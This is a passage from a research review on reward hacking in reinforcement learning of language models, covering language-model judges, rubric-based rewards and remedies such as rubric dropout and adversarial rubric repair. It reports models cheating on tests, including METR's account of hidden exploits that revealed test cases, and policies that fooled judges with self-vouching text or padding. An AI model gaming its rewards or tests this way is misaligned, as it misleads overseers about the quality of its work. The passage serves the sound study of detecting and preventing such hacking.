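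Wang and colleagues found a case in which a language-model judge may have missed reward hacking because it shared the bias in the reward. They trained one model on instruction-following tasks with a bonus for self-praise and another without the bonus. The model trained with the bonus scored lower on IFBench, a benchmark of verifiable instructions (23.7 against 33.3), but higher on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares replies (10.5 against 8.5). Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge also favors self-praising replies, but they did not test this. When they used the same bonus in training on health questions, the Arena-Hard score was lower with the bonus than without it (8.5 against 10.6).

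Emotional conversation rarely has a benchmark like IFBench that could show when the evaluator is wrong. The evaluator may also have supplied training data, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did for Echo-N1, and some policies learn to deceive even judges much stronger than the one used to train them. Language-model judges are also unstable. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) says that even reordering the options can shift their results by as much as the improvements that papers report. It recommends checking responses with a program instead wherever one exists.

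### Reward hacking in checkable tasks

Models also hack rewards in mathematics and coding, where answers can be checked. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer.

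| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The evaluation concerned a finished model, not a training run, but it shows that cheating can badly compromise even a task with a checkable answer. METR could still measure the effect because it had a definition of cheating (exploiting bugs in the environment or using strategies the task forbids). It could find the attempts that met the definition, count them and recalculate the results with those attempts scored as failures or as successes. Nobody could do the same for undeserved flattery from a companion chatbot without a rule for telling which flattery was undeserved. METR's count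 covers only the cheating it detected, and it warns that a later model with fewer visible faults may have learned to hide them.

*AffectGPT-RL*, the emotion-recognition model that learned to list many emotion words, has a task close to emotional conversation, but the researchers could compare its lists with the length of an answer key. Besides the penalty that divides the key's length by the answer's, they tried a stricter one and a milder one. For a twelve-word answer and a four-word key, the stricter penalty keeps one ninth of the reward and the milder one keeps a little over half. All three stopped the overlong lists, though the strictest also caused the reward to degrade. The benchmark score was 68.39 without a penalty and between 67.60 and 68.05 with one. The hacked model scored best because the benchmark, even with an answer key, ignored redundant words just as the reward did. The researchers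 noticed the problem by looking at the outputs, and a one-line formula then fixed it. A comforting reply has no key whose length could set the limit, and some users need a long reply.

Flaws in coding tasks can also be repaired more securely than flaws in a language-model judge. Gupta and Joshi report that a persistent attacker found a patch known to be wrong that still passed the tests in 28.5 percent of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark. But an automated procedure repaired 9 of 11 hackable coding tasks for $3.60, and in another study stricter graders cut the exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent without lowering the success rate. In a study of language-model judges, retraining a judge on meaningless tokens that had fooled it prevented all eight of the collapses seen earlier in training, but a new search found other tokens that fooled the retrained judges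 between 8.75 and 31 percent of the time. A judge has to generalize from the examples in its retraining, whereas a new unit test permanently rules out the behavior it tests for.

The two kinds of task therefore differ in how easily people can recognize and patch exploits, which occur in both. Some hacks in code are hard to recognize too. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a language model looking for hacks scored only between 0 and 0.4 out of 1 on those that depended on the meaning of the code, even when it could compare ten attempts. And some hacks in emotional conversation are easy to patch, because a program can cap the length of a reply or count how many replies begin with "Okay". A patch needs a rule that the hack breaks and good replies obey. A rule against calling the user's idea brilliant would also exclude some good replies, because some users' ideas are brilliant.

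## Does a more accurate judge prevent reward hacking?

When no simple rule separates hacks from good replies, developers can try to improve the judge. They usually measure improvement by held-out accuracy. In the Echo-N1 project, Zhang and colleagues tested two judges of empathy and two of human-likeness. In each pair, the judge with higher held-out accuracy was the worse choice because the policy hacked it.

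| Judge | Standard test | Harder test | Behavior in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy: WorldPM (scalar) | 98.0% | 78.3% | replies grew to the maximum length |
| Empathy: 32B generative judge | 93.3% | 69.0% | reward grew steadily |
| Human-likeness, without context | 90.8% | 90.6% | replies ignored the user |
| Human-likeness, with context | 89.5% | 31.3% | usable |

The standard tests resembled the judges' training data. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the replies in the empathy judges' training pairs, while Kimi-K2 wrote the replies in their harder test. The harder test for the human-likeness judges consisted of hacked outputs saved from an earlier run.

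WorldPM's lead over the generative judge is smaller than the table suggests. The generative judge compares two replies and may favor whichever comes first, so it got credit only if it chose correctly in both orders. WorldPM scores each reply separately, so order cannot affect it. On the standard test, where the replies were familiar, the generative judge was right in both orders for 93.3 percent of pairs. Even if it was right in one order for all the others, its average accuracy across the two orders would be 96.7 percent, still below WorldPM's 98.0. On the unfamiliar Kimi-K2 replies, the same calculation gives a range of 69.0 to 84.5 percent. WorldPM's 78.3 falls within that range, so either judge may have been more accurate.

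The generative judge's run was stable, but this does not prove that the judge was harder to hack, because the human-likeness reward was used alongside it. A prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92.0 percent on the strict measure for the Kimi-K2 replies, well above the known minimum for either judge, but its prompts ran to thousands of tokens, making it too slow and expensive for training. The project therefore can't show whether accuracy on unfamiliar replies would have been a better guide than accuracy on familiar ones.

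The two human-likeness judges can be compared more directly because both were given the same kind of test. The judge without context caught nine in ten of the old hacks, most of which were recognizable from their broken style. But it couldn't tell whether a reply fitted the user's message, and no test made of isolated replies could have revealed that. The judge with context missed more than two thirds of the old hacks and still worked. Testing a judge on past exploits shows whether it would repeat an old mistake, but a new policy may never exploit that mistake or may exploit a different one.

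### Mistakes that matter and mistakes that don't

Accuracy counts every wrong comparison equally, but some mistakes affect training far more than others. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze which replies gain probability as a policy learns. In the simplest version of their model, the number that determines a reply's probability (its logit) grows at the rate

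π(y) · (r(y) − r̄)

where π(y) is the current probability of reply y, r(y) is its reward and r̄ is the policy's average reward. A reply gains ground only if it beats the average, and common replies move faster than rare ones.

A judge's accuracy counts these mistakes equally, but they differ in how much they harm training. Suppose a judge ranks a platitude above a curt brush-off that was slightly better. If both score below the average, training makes both less likely, and the mistake does almost no harm. Ranking flattery above a perceptive reply is much worse if the policy often flatters.

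A judge's mistake can even help the policy improve. Suppose 40 percent of a policy's replies offer competent sympathy, which beats the average by 1 point, and 1 percent are exceptional replies that beat it by 4. The formula gives rates of 0.4 and 0.04, so the competent reply gains probability ten times faster. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can remain stuck near such mediocre replies for an arbitrarily long time. A judge that wrongly scores them low can steer the policy away from them, and the policy may then improve faster than it would with the true reward.

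They also prove that the judge's errors make little difference if they are on replies that the starting policy hardly ever writes. This may be why Echo-N1's judge with context was usable despite missing most of the old hacks. However, the proof requires the starting probability of the misjudged replies to be below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time, so errors that are harmless in a short run may matter in a long one. The proofs also assume a single prompt, exact gradients and a much simpler policy than a real language model.

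Shang and colleagues used the theory to design measures of accuracy that weight each mistake by the harm it is likely to do. Across three families of language models, these measures usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. This is partly because the harm a mistake does depends on the policy being trained, so a judge that works well for one policy can work badly for another.

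Practical experiments suggest the same. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, used 17 of them to train separate policies with PPO. The benchmark score helped identify poor reward models, but all those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Performance dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when the reward model had been trained on a different mix of prompts. These runs used a KL penalty to keep the policy close to its starting point, which may have limited how much a more accurate judge could help. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) also reports that two reward models, with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters, did about equally well on preference tests but performed differently in reinforcement learning.

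### Judges that reason before they score

A judge that writes out its reasoning might be harder to fool than one that gives a score at once. Liu and colleagues tested this with judges built from Qwen3 models. Their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, labeled about 164,000 training examples with scores from 0 to 9. Some judges learned to predict the score directly. Others first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, a process called distillation, and then received reinforcement learning with the reward

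r = 1 − (ŝ − s)²/81

where ŝ is the judge's score and s is the gold judge's. A score that is 3 points off earns 0.89, and one that is 9 points off earns nothing. This second stage mainly taught the judges to produce well-formed verdicts.

Liu and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with the gold judge on 738 held-out examples, then used the judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In the table, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 100 means perfect agreement.

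| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Outcome according to gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | reward hacking |
| 4B, distilled reasoning | 85.9 | high scores |
| 8B, distilled reasoning | 89.3 | high scores |

The judge with the highest agreement in the table led to hacking, while a judge less than a third of its size, with lower agreement, led to high gold scores. Agreement was more informative among judges of the same kind. Among 8B judges with distilled reasoning, one that reasoned in about 43 tokens had an agreement of only 79.9 and led to more severe hacking than one that used about 200 tokens. The full version in the table used nearly 1,000. Among judges without reasoning, the larger ones that delayed the hacking generally also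 allowed a higher peak.

With distilled reasoning, the policies' gold scores rose slowly until somewhere between 700 and 1,000 training steps and then climbed quickly. But when Liu and colleagues read the replies of one of these policies, trained from Llama-3.1-8B with the 4B judge, they found that it had learned a formula for getting high scores from the judge. All 100 replies they inspected left the request unfulfilled and included text that vouched for their own quality. The gold judge still failed to detect the pattern after its instructions were changed to target it.

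The formula also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing portion of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compared the policy's replies with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the policy won 89.6 percent of the time, while Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model, scored 85.2 percent. On the portion with harder prompts, the policy scored only 39.1 percent. The other two policies, trained from Qwen models, did worse on the benchmark.

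Judges that compared two replies directly produced the same pattern. A judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge in 90.0 percent of pairs, and the policy hacked it. A reasoning judge agreed in 94.8 percent, and the policy trained with it again fooled the evaluators, scoring 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 percent on hard prompts.

A plausible explanation is that a small judge has some weaknesses of its own and shares others with larger models. Distillation seems to remove many of its own weaknesses by making it reason like the gold judge. The policy then has to exploit a weakness that both judges share, which the gold judge's scores can't reveal. If so, a judge that is more accurate when measured against a gold judge can make hacking harder to detect. A reply that doesn't do what the user asked is also worse for them than one that is only too long.

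Reasoning still has some use despite this. The policy took hundreds of steps to discover the formula, and a developer who read the replies would have noticed it at once. A companion chatbot that vouched for its own empathy would be just as easy to notice. Shared weaknesses that favor pleasant, plausible replies, such as a bias toward flattery, would be much harder to spot by reading.

### What a stronger verifier improves

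The best evidence that a more accurate judge helps comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study by Scale AI researchers. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, rewarded it for meeting lists of criteria, and changed only the judge that checked those criteria. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of a panel of three leading models on 82.9 percent of criteria in medicine and 75.8 percent in science. The strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, agreed on 92.1 percent in both.

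To track hacking, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit. They asked what share of that credit the whole panel rejected:

exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN

For each criterion, w is its weight. N is 1 if the verifier credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, 25 training steps earlier. J is 1 if all three panel models mark the criterion as unmet. Both are otherwise 0. Suppose a policy newly gets credit for acknowledging that the user's colleagues dismissed an idea (weight 5) and for asking about their objections (weight 3). If the panel unanimously rejects only the second credit, the exploitation rate is 3/(5 + 3), or 37.5 percent.

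| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak verifier, the panel judged that most of what the policy was newly getting credit for by the end of training was absent. The verifier's reward kept rising sharply, while the reward based on the panel's verdicts rose much less and then leveled off. With the strong verifier, the two rewards stayed close together. Medical policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise under the weak verifier, about 25 points from roughly 39 percent, so using a more capable policy did not solve the problem.

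The trend in this rate is more informative than its level. Even without any hacking, a verifier that sometimes errs at random will credit some criteria it rejected at the previous checkpoint, and such errors are overrepresented among new credits. The rate can also rise because the policy has run out of real improvements to make, which leaves mistakes as a larger share of new credits. However, a credit counts as false only if the panel is unanimous, which keeps the rate down.

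HealthBench, an outside benchmark, supports the conclusion that quality really fell. Physicians wrote its criteria, though a language model, GPT-4.1, did the grading here. Under the weak verifier, the medical policy's score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. Under the strong verifier, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at the end. Each configuration had only one training run, so the exact timing may be partly due to chance.

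The researchers also used language models to sort 53,447 mistaken credits into three kinds. The following examples apply these kinds to the case of the user whose idea was dismissed.

- In 36.0 percent of cases, the reply met only part of a criterion. A verifier might give full credit for "acknowledges the hurt and asks about the objections" when the reply only acknowledges the hurt.
- In 34.6 percent, the verifier treated something unstated as if the reply had stated it. An encouraging tone might earn credit for "says that one rejection does not settle the idea's worth".
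- In 29.4 percent, the verifier accepted a match that was too loose. The remark that work can be stressful might count as mentioning the dismissed idea.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many such mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of the three kinds were nearly identical and hardly changed during training. A stronger verifier apparently makes the same kinds of mistakes less often. All three kinds favor vague replies, which in emotional conversation would include stock reassurance.

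The two verifiers look much closer on a conventional test, which compares their grades with those of human experts. GPT-4o-mini's macro-F1 was 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, while the strong verifier's was 80.2 and 80.1. The test ranked them correctly, but their scores differed by only four to six points, whereas exploitation differed sevenfold. The experts had graded replies by older GPT-4 models, not by the policies in training.

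The strong verifier probably helps less in emotional dialogue than in medicine and science. Many medical criteria depend on whether a reply contains a particular fact, whereas careful readers often disagree about whether a reply is comforting, so a larger model may have less of an advantage. Even a verifier that applied every criterion perfectly could reward a bad reply if the criteria left out something important.

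The strong verifier is the same model that Liu and colleagues used as their gold judge, which a policy learned to fool completely. The two results are compatible. Scale AI had the model check specific criteria, whereas Liu and colleagues asked it for an overall score. The Scale AI runs also ended after about 475 steps, well before the point where gold scores surged in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Nobody knows whether the exploitation rate would have stayed flat for another 500 steps.

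### Generous errors and random errors

Accuracy also doesn't show the direction of a judge's mistakes. In science, GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit on 19.8 percent of criteria and wrongly withheld it on 4.4 percent. Withheld credit can discourage a good reply, but the policy can exploit only undeserved credit, because training reinforces whatever earned it.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) isolates this difference in a setting where the true reward can be calculated exactly. When the verifier consistently scored answers too high, a gap between the proxy reward and the true reward opened within the first steps and kept widening. The hacked policy padded its answers, though word counts did not distinguish it from the other runs. When the verifier instead made random errors in judging individual features of the answer, the true reward fell gradually as the errors became more frequent.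 The verifier's score fell faster, so the policy ended up better than its training reward suggested.

Monitors, the models used to detect hacking during training, show a similar effect. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that simulated monitors with random errors matched or outperformed realistic monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

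These results fit Gao and colleagues' distinction between independent noise and errors that a policy can exploit. If a judge gives an extra point to one reply in ten at random, the policy can't learn to earn the point more often. But a policy soon learns to call every user brave if the judge gives the point to every reply that does so. This second judge may well be the more accurate of the two if few of the test replies call the user brave.

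A developer choosing a judge for emotional conversation should check which bad replies it overrates and how consistently, as well as how often it is wrong. A judge that is somewhat noisy and scores replies slightly too low could be preferable to one that is more accurate on tests but consistently overrates flattery. Noise still slows learning and lowers the quality that the policy reaches.

### Why a test before training can't certify a judge

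A more accurate judge can lengthen the period of useful training and raise the policy's peak quality. The judge's test score does not show how long that period will last, because training changes the replies the judge has to assess.

A judge that is accurate on the starting policy's replies can be wrong about most replies after optimization. Suppose a judge scores every reply correctly except those of one rare kind, which are worthless but get 1 point more than all others. If they make up 1 in 1,000 of the starting policy's replies, the judge's accuracy on that policy is 99.9 percent. A random test set of 738 replies, the size that Liu and colleagues used, has a 48 percent chance of containing no reply of this kind. By the formula that Shapira and colleagues derived for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, optimizing with a strength of β = 10 raises the share of worthless replies from 0.1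 to about 96 percent. The judge's accuracy then falls to about 4 percent, although its weights haven't changed.

Real training may never reach this ideal policy, and Shang and colleagues' result on rare replies explains why getting close can take a long time. But something similar has happened in mathematics. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a small language model that had done well in static tests checked answers during training. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o also graded answers to 1,000 sampled training questions. The verifier's rewards and GPT-4o's diverged sharply after about 450 training steps, so a developer who had stopped at step 400 could have concluded that the verifier was safe. After the divergence, the policy's accuracy on benchmarks dropped, and training eventually collapsed.

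The outcome also depends on how many hacks the policy starts with. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives the share of truly correct answers as p(1 − q), where p is the share of answers the verifier accepts and q is the share of accepted answers that are hacks. If p rises from 60 to 80 percent while q rises from 30 to 50 percent, the share of truly correct answers falls from 42 to 40 percent. In the experiments, correctness fell from the beginning when q started at 50 percent, began to fall only later when q started at 30 percent, and rose throughout when q started at 10 percent. The verifier's record of acceptances fit more than one of these patterns, so it was not enough on its own to tell which one the training was following.

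Testing the judge on a broader set of replies before training helps, but it can't remove the problem. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, notes that training moves a policy toward the cases that its verifier gets wrong, so a correction can stop working after the next round of training. The survey recommends using a panel of verifiers kept out of training to recheck the outputs that the training verifier passed, and reporting the fraction that the panel rejects. For a companion chatbot, this means judging replies from the current policy, including kinds of reply missing from the original test. The panel would probably have caught WorldPM's preference for length. It would have passed the formula that fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 if its members had the same weakness, so someone also has to read the replies.

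## Does breaking the reward into separate criteria prevent reward hacking?

If a judge gives the flattering reply about the dismissed idea a single overall score of 8, developers cannot tell whether warmth or flattery earned the points. With a rubric, a verifier answers several narrower questions instead. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, name control as another advantage, since developers can decide which aspects of a reply earn reward. Using separate criteria removes some hacks but makes another possible, in which a policy satisfies every written criterion and still gives a worse reply.

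*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the Scale AI study of weak and strong verifiers, computes the reward as

R = [Σ w·g over wanted criteria + Σ |w|·(1 − g) over unwanted criteria] / Σ |w| over all criteria

Here w is a criterion's weight, which is negative for unwanted features, and g is 1 if the verifier finds the feature in the reply and 0 if it does not. A reply therefore earns credit both for what it includes and for what it avoids, and the result lies between 0 and 1. An invented rubric for the user whose colleagues dismissed an idea might have three wanted criteria and one unwanted one:

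| Reply | Acknowledges the hurt (+4) | Asks about the meeting (+2) | Offers a next step (+2) | Runs down the colleagues (−2) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | yes | yes | no | no | 0.8 |
| Practical | no | yes | yes | no | 0.6 |
| Platitude | no | no | no | no | 0.2 |
| Flattering | no | no | no | yes | 0 |

The sympathetic reply earns 4 + 2 points for what it includes and 2 for not insulting the colleagues, for a score of 8 out of 10, or 0.8. The flattering reply now ranks last, which fixes the original problem. But a longer reply that does all three wanted things and also calls the idea brilliant earns the full 1.0, because no criterion covers unearned praise. A reply that does all three and insults the colleagues earns 0.8, the same as the sympathetic one, because points for wanted features can make up for unwanted ones.

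### When a correctly applied rubric favors the worse reply

The Scale AI researchers looked for this kind of hack in the medical policy they had trained with the strong verifier, whose verdicts stayed close to those of their panel of three leading models. The panel compared the trained policy's answers with the starting model's, once with the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4 percent when it did not.

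The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, overall quality by 1.02, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. All three models' ratings changed in the same directions.

A preference expressed without a rubric is not ground truth either. Asking the panel to rate conciseness may have led it to give length more weight than a patient would. But the fall in factual correctness is harder to explain as a difference in taste, and a medical answer is not better if it is more complete but less correct.

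Better verification reduced the damage. In a separate comparison of all four training runs, overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with the weak verifier, but by 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong one. Even in the best of the four runs, science with the strong verifier, the trained policy won only 37.6 percent of comparisons made without a rubric.

This also weakens the evidence from HealthBench, where the policy trained with the strong verifier improved. HealthBench uses rubrics too, and most of the weight in them goes to criteria that reward an answer for including particular content. A policy that has learned to include more content would score well whether or not patients preferred its answers.

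### Why lists of wanted content lead to long replies

The researchers used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from the training rubrics for 500 prompts. Criteria that a reply meets by containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2 percent of the weight. Criteria that require a reply to avoid something, or to pass an independent fact check by the verifier, carried 8.6 percent. On HealthBench, the corresponding shares were 76.1 and 22.5 percent.

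An extra sentence can meet a presence criterion but will hardly ever make a reply fail one it already meets. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted presence criteria and a reply about the dismissed idea meets four. Adding a paragraph with a one-in-three chance of meeting a fifth raises the expected reward by about 0.03. The rubric has no penalty for tedium, so training reinforces adding the paragraph, even though a user who mentioned the meeting in passing might have wanted only two sentences.

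The medical run fits this account. Training raised the share of presence criteria that the policy met from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. After weighting, the gain on presence criteria adds roughly 13 points out of 100 to the reward, and the loss on absence criteria subtracts less than 0.2. Answers grew much longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer, but length was not linked to how many absence criteria an answer met. These are correlations from one run per configuration. Testing the account directly would require changing the weights and training again, which the researchers leave to future work.

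Adding more absence criteria may not prevent every failure, because failures are harder to list than successes. A rubric's author can easily write "acknowledges the hurt", but excluding presumption, false cheer, premature advice, unearned praise and stock reassurance takes at least five more criteria, and a policy may still fail in a way that none of them covers.

### Rewarding different criteria at each step

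Shan and Shao treat a written rubric as a single estimate of what good replies require, and describe rubric hacking as overfitting to that estimate. One way to limit overfitting is to keep changing the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random share of the criteria at each training step, keeping at least three, and computes the reward from those that remain. All replies to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, since comparing replies on different criteria would be meaningless. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

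In the example above, dropping "acknowledges the hurt" for one step lowers the sympathetic reply's reward from 0.8 to 0.67 and raises the practical reply's from 0.6 to 1.0. Averaged over many steps, dropout doesn't change which replies score higher, but it adds noise, and the amount depends on how a reply's lead is spread across the criteria. Suppose one reply leads its group by 8 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of eight. If each criterion has a 50 percent chance of being dropped, both replies have an average lead of 4 points, but the standard deviation is 4 for the first and only about 1.4 for the second. Training should therefore reinforce a broad improvement more steadily than a trick that satisfies one heavily weighted criterion. The paper offers this as an intuition and does not claim to have established the mechanism.

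The experiments trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. They tested medical policies on HealthBench-Hard and science policies on ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model, averaged over steps 400 to 600. "Overclaimed" is the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited and the gold judge rejected.

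| Share of criteria dropped | Medical gold score | Medical overclaimed | Science gold score | Science overclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 40.4% | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 38.9% | 56.8 | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 37.2% | 57.4 | 29.5% |

Dropout hardly changed each run's best score, but it slowed the decline afterwards without stopping it. In science, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The advantage lasted when the researchers extended the runs to two passes through the data. Results for smaller models were less consistent, and the smallest one gained nothing in medicine from dropping half the criteria. In the 8-billion-parameter medical run, dropping 60 percent of the criteria produced a slightly worse policy than no dropout.

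Dropping criteria at random works less well when several are near-duplicates. A rubric for comfort might include "validates the user's feelings", "shows understanding" and "responds with empathy". The phrase "that sounds really hard" could satisfy all three. If each criterion independently has a 50 percent chance of being dropped, they are all dropped together only 12.5 percent of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, which raises the figure to 50 percent. Block Dropout improved the gold score and reduced overclaiming at every model size in both subjects.

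The opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria on which the policy's replies differ most, did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. It lowered the medical gold score to 27.0 and raised overclaiming to 42.2 percent. The paper suggests that the criteria with the largest differences may be the ones the policy is learning to exploit.

Dropout seems less promising for the problem of long replies. A padded reply that meets many criteria at once resembles the second reply in the example, and dropout hardly changes that reply's lead. These experiments also couldn't test whether dropout helps with padding, because the gold judge graded replies on the same benchmark criteria as GPT-4o-mini. It could detect when a reply got credit for something it didn't contain, but not when including everything made a reply worse. The gains in medicine also came mainly from clinical content. Communication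 criteria are the closest to emotional conversation, and the gold judge accepted 35.4 percent of them without dropout and 35.9 percent with half the criteria dropped.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Missing criteria need a different remedy, and *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, RubricArmor, that tries to find them before the policy can exploit the gaps. It starts with a language model's rubric for one request. An attacker model then tries to write a bad reply that meets every criterion. The attack succeeds if the verifier awards full marks and a separate quality judge confirms a serious defect. A repair model revises the rubric, and the system keeps the revision only if the bad reply now fails a criterion and a reviewing model finds the valid criteria intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and ends early after three rounds without an accepted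 change.

In an example from Yang and colleagues, a reply correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia. The original rubric checked only the capital, so the reply got full marks until the repair added the missing check. With the invented rubric for the dismissed idea, an attacker could submit the reply that meets all three wanted criteria but also calls the idea brilliant. The repair might add the criterion "does not judge the idea before hearing the objections".

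The main test measured how often a rubric gave the better of two replies the higher score, averaged over nine sets of comparisons. Rubrics from a single prompt scored 70.11 percent, those from the strongest rival method 73.97 percent, and those from RubricArmor 77.09 percent. Most of the gain depended on having the attacker write actual bad replies. Accuracy was 71.69 percent when the attacker only described possible defects, and 72.80 percent when it wrote replies that met the rubric without trying to make them bad. The rubrics stayed about the same length, going from an average of 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on one benchmark, so the improvement came mainly from better criteria rather than longer lists.

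Higher accuracy on fixed comparisons does not guarantee better training, so Yang and colleagues also trained three policies with 3 to 7 billion parameters on rubrics for 2,000 user requests. RubricArmor came first in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure, though often narrowly. With the 7-billion-parameter policy, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was slightly lower than the strongest rival's (39.64 against 39.99 percent), but after a correction for length it led by 33.64 to 31.89 percent. Its advantage therefore did not come from longer replies, which Yang and colleagues call indirect evidence that the method reduces hacking. Scores for finished policies don't show whether or when the reward and the quality of replies diverged during training.

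The method also relies on the quality judge to recognize a defect. This is easy when a reply says Paris is in Asia. In the example of the dismissed idea, the judge has to decide whether the praise was unearned, and a model that rates flattery highly may accept the reply, leaving the gap in the rubric unfixed. Even with a good quality judge, the attacker has only seven rounds to find weaknesses, while a policy may train against the finished rubric for hundreds of steps.

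### Criteria that follow the conversation

In emotional dialogue, a rubric that fits one turn can also be wrong a few turns later. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* that a user may first need reassurance, then understanding, and later help with what to do next. Their method, CARE, writes a new rubric at each turn. Every rubric covers three kinds of empathy: cognitive (understanding the user's situation and helping them see it more clearly), affective (recognizing and accepting their feelings) and proactive (strengthening their ability to act). The weight of each kind and the detailed criteria under it change between turns. To calculate the reward, CARE averages the scores on the criteria for each kind, multiplies each average by that kind's weight, and adds the results.

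The weights matter because they can determine which reply gets the higher reward. In an invented example, a soothing reply scores 0.4 on cognitive, 0.9 on affective and 0.1 on proactive empathy, while a practical reply scores 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9 on the same criteria.

| Weights (cognitive, affective, proactive) | Soothing reply | Practical reply |
|---|---|---|
| Equal at every turn | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| User has just described the meeting (0.25, 0.60, 0.15) | 0.66 | 0.44 |
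| User asks how to present the idea again (0.30, 0.20, 0.50) | 0.35 | 0.66 |

With equal weights, the practical reply always wins, even when the user has only begun to say what happened.

Huang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write these rubrics from the conversation so far. They first trained it to imitate about 1,500 examples based on annotated support dialogues. They then used reinforcement learning on 2,800 pairs of replies that human annotators had compared. The reward was higher when the model's rubric scored the preferred reply higher, and a smaller part of it depended on whether the rubric's weights matched the support strategies in that reply. They kept the rubric writer fixed while training the policy, and scored all candidate replies at a given turn with the same rubric.

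All the methods compared started from the same 7-billion-parameter model. Of the four baselines, PERM and Kardia-R1 use largely fixed empathy criteria, RLVER uses a simulated user's emotion score, and MICA works out how much each turn contributed to a long support dialogue. Huang and colleagues replaced the rewards in RLVER and MICA with their own and left the rest of both methods unchanged. The table gives results for the RLVER version. SentientBench and EMPA test whole conversations with simulated users, while EQBench3 uses role-play and transcript analysis.

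| Benchmark and judge | RLVER | MICA | CARE with RLVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentientBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.53 | 78.98 | 91.41 |
| SentientBench, GPT-5.5 | 64.96 | 82.51 | 96.50 |
| EQBench3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 44.23 | 51.47 | 55.88 |
| EMPA, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26.05 | 52.10 | 95.77 |
| EMPA, GPT-5.5 | 19.19 | 25.42 | 38.44 |

CARE led under every judge, but the size of its lead on EMPA depended heavily on the judge model. A human test also supports the ranking. Fifteen annotators with psychology-related backgrounds chose the best of three unlabeled replies, picking CARE's 51.5 percent of the time, RLVER's 24.6 percent and MICA's 23.9 percent.

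Changing the criteria lowered CARE's score more than changing the weights did. On SentientBench with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge, equal weights reduced the score from 91.41 to 64.20. Replacing the turn-by-turn criteria with six fixed ones, two for each kind of empathy, reduced the score to 41.62. A stock phrase can satisfy a general criterion in every conversation, which may explain part of the difference.

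The rubrics still make mistakes. On 166 held-out pairs, they favored the reply people preferred in 59.4 percent of cases, tied in 11.5 percent and favored the other reply in 29.1 percent. A policy could exploit these mistakes if they follow a pattern, and comparing finished policies cannot show whether it did. Training also lasted only 100 steps, which may have been too short for slower hacks to develop. In the medical run without dropout, the gold score did not peak until around step 240.

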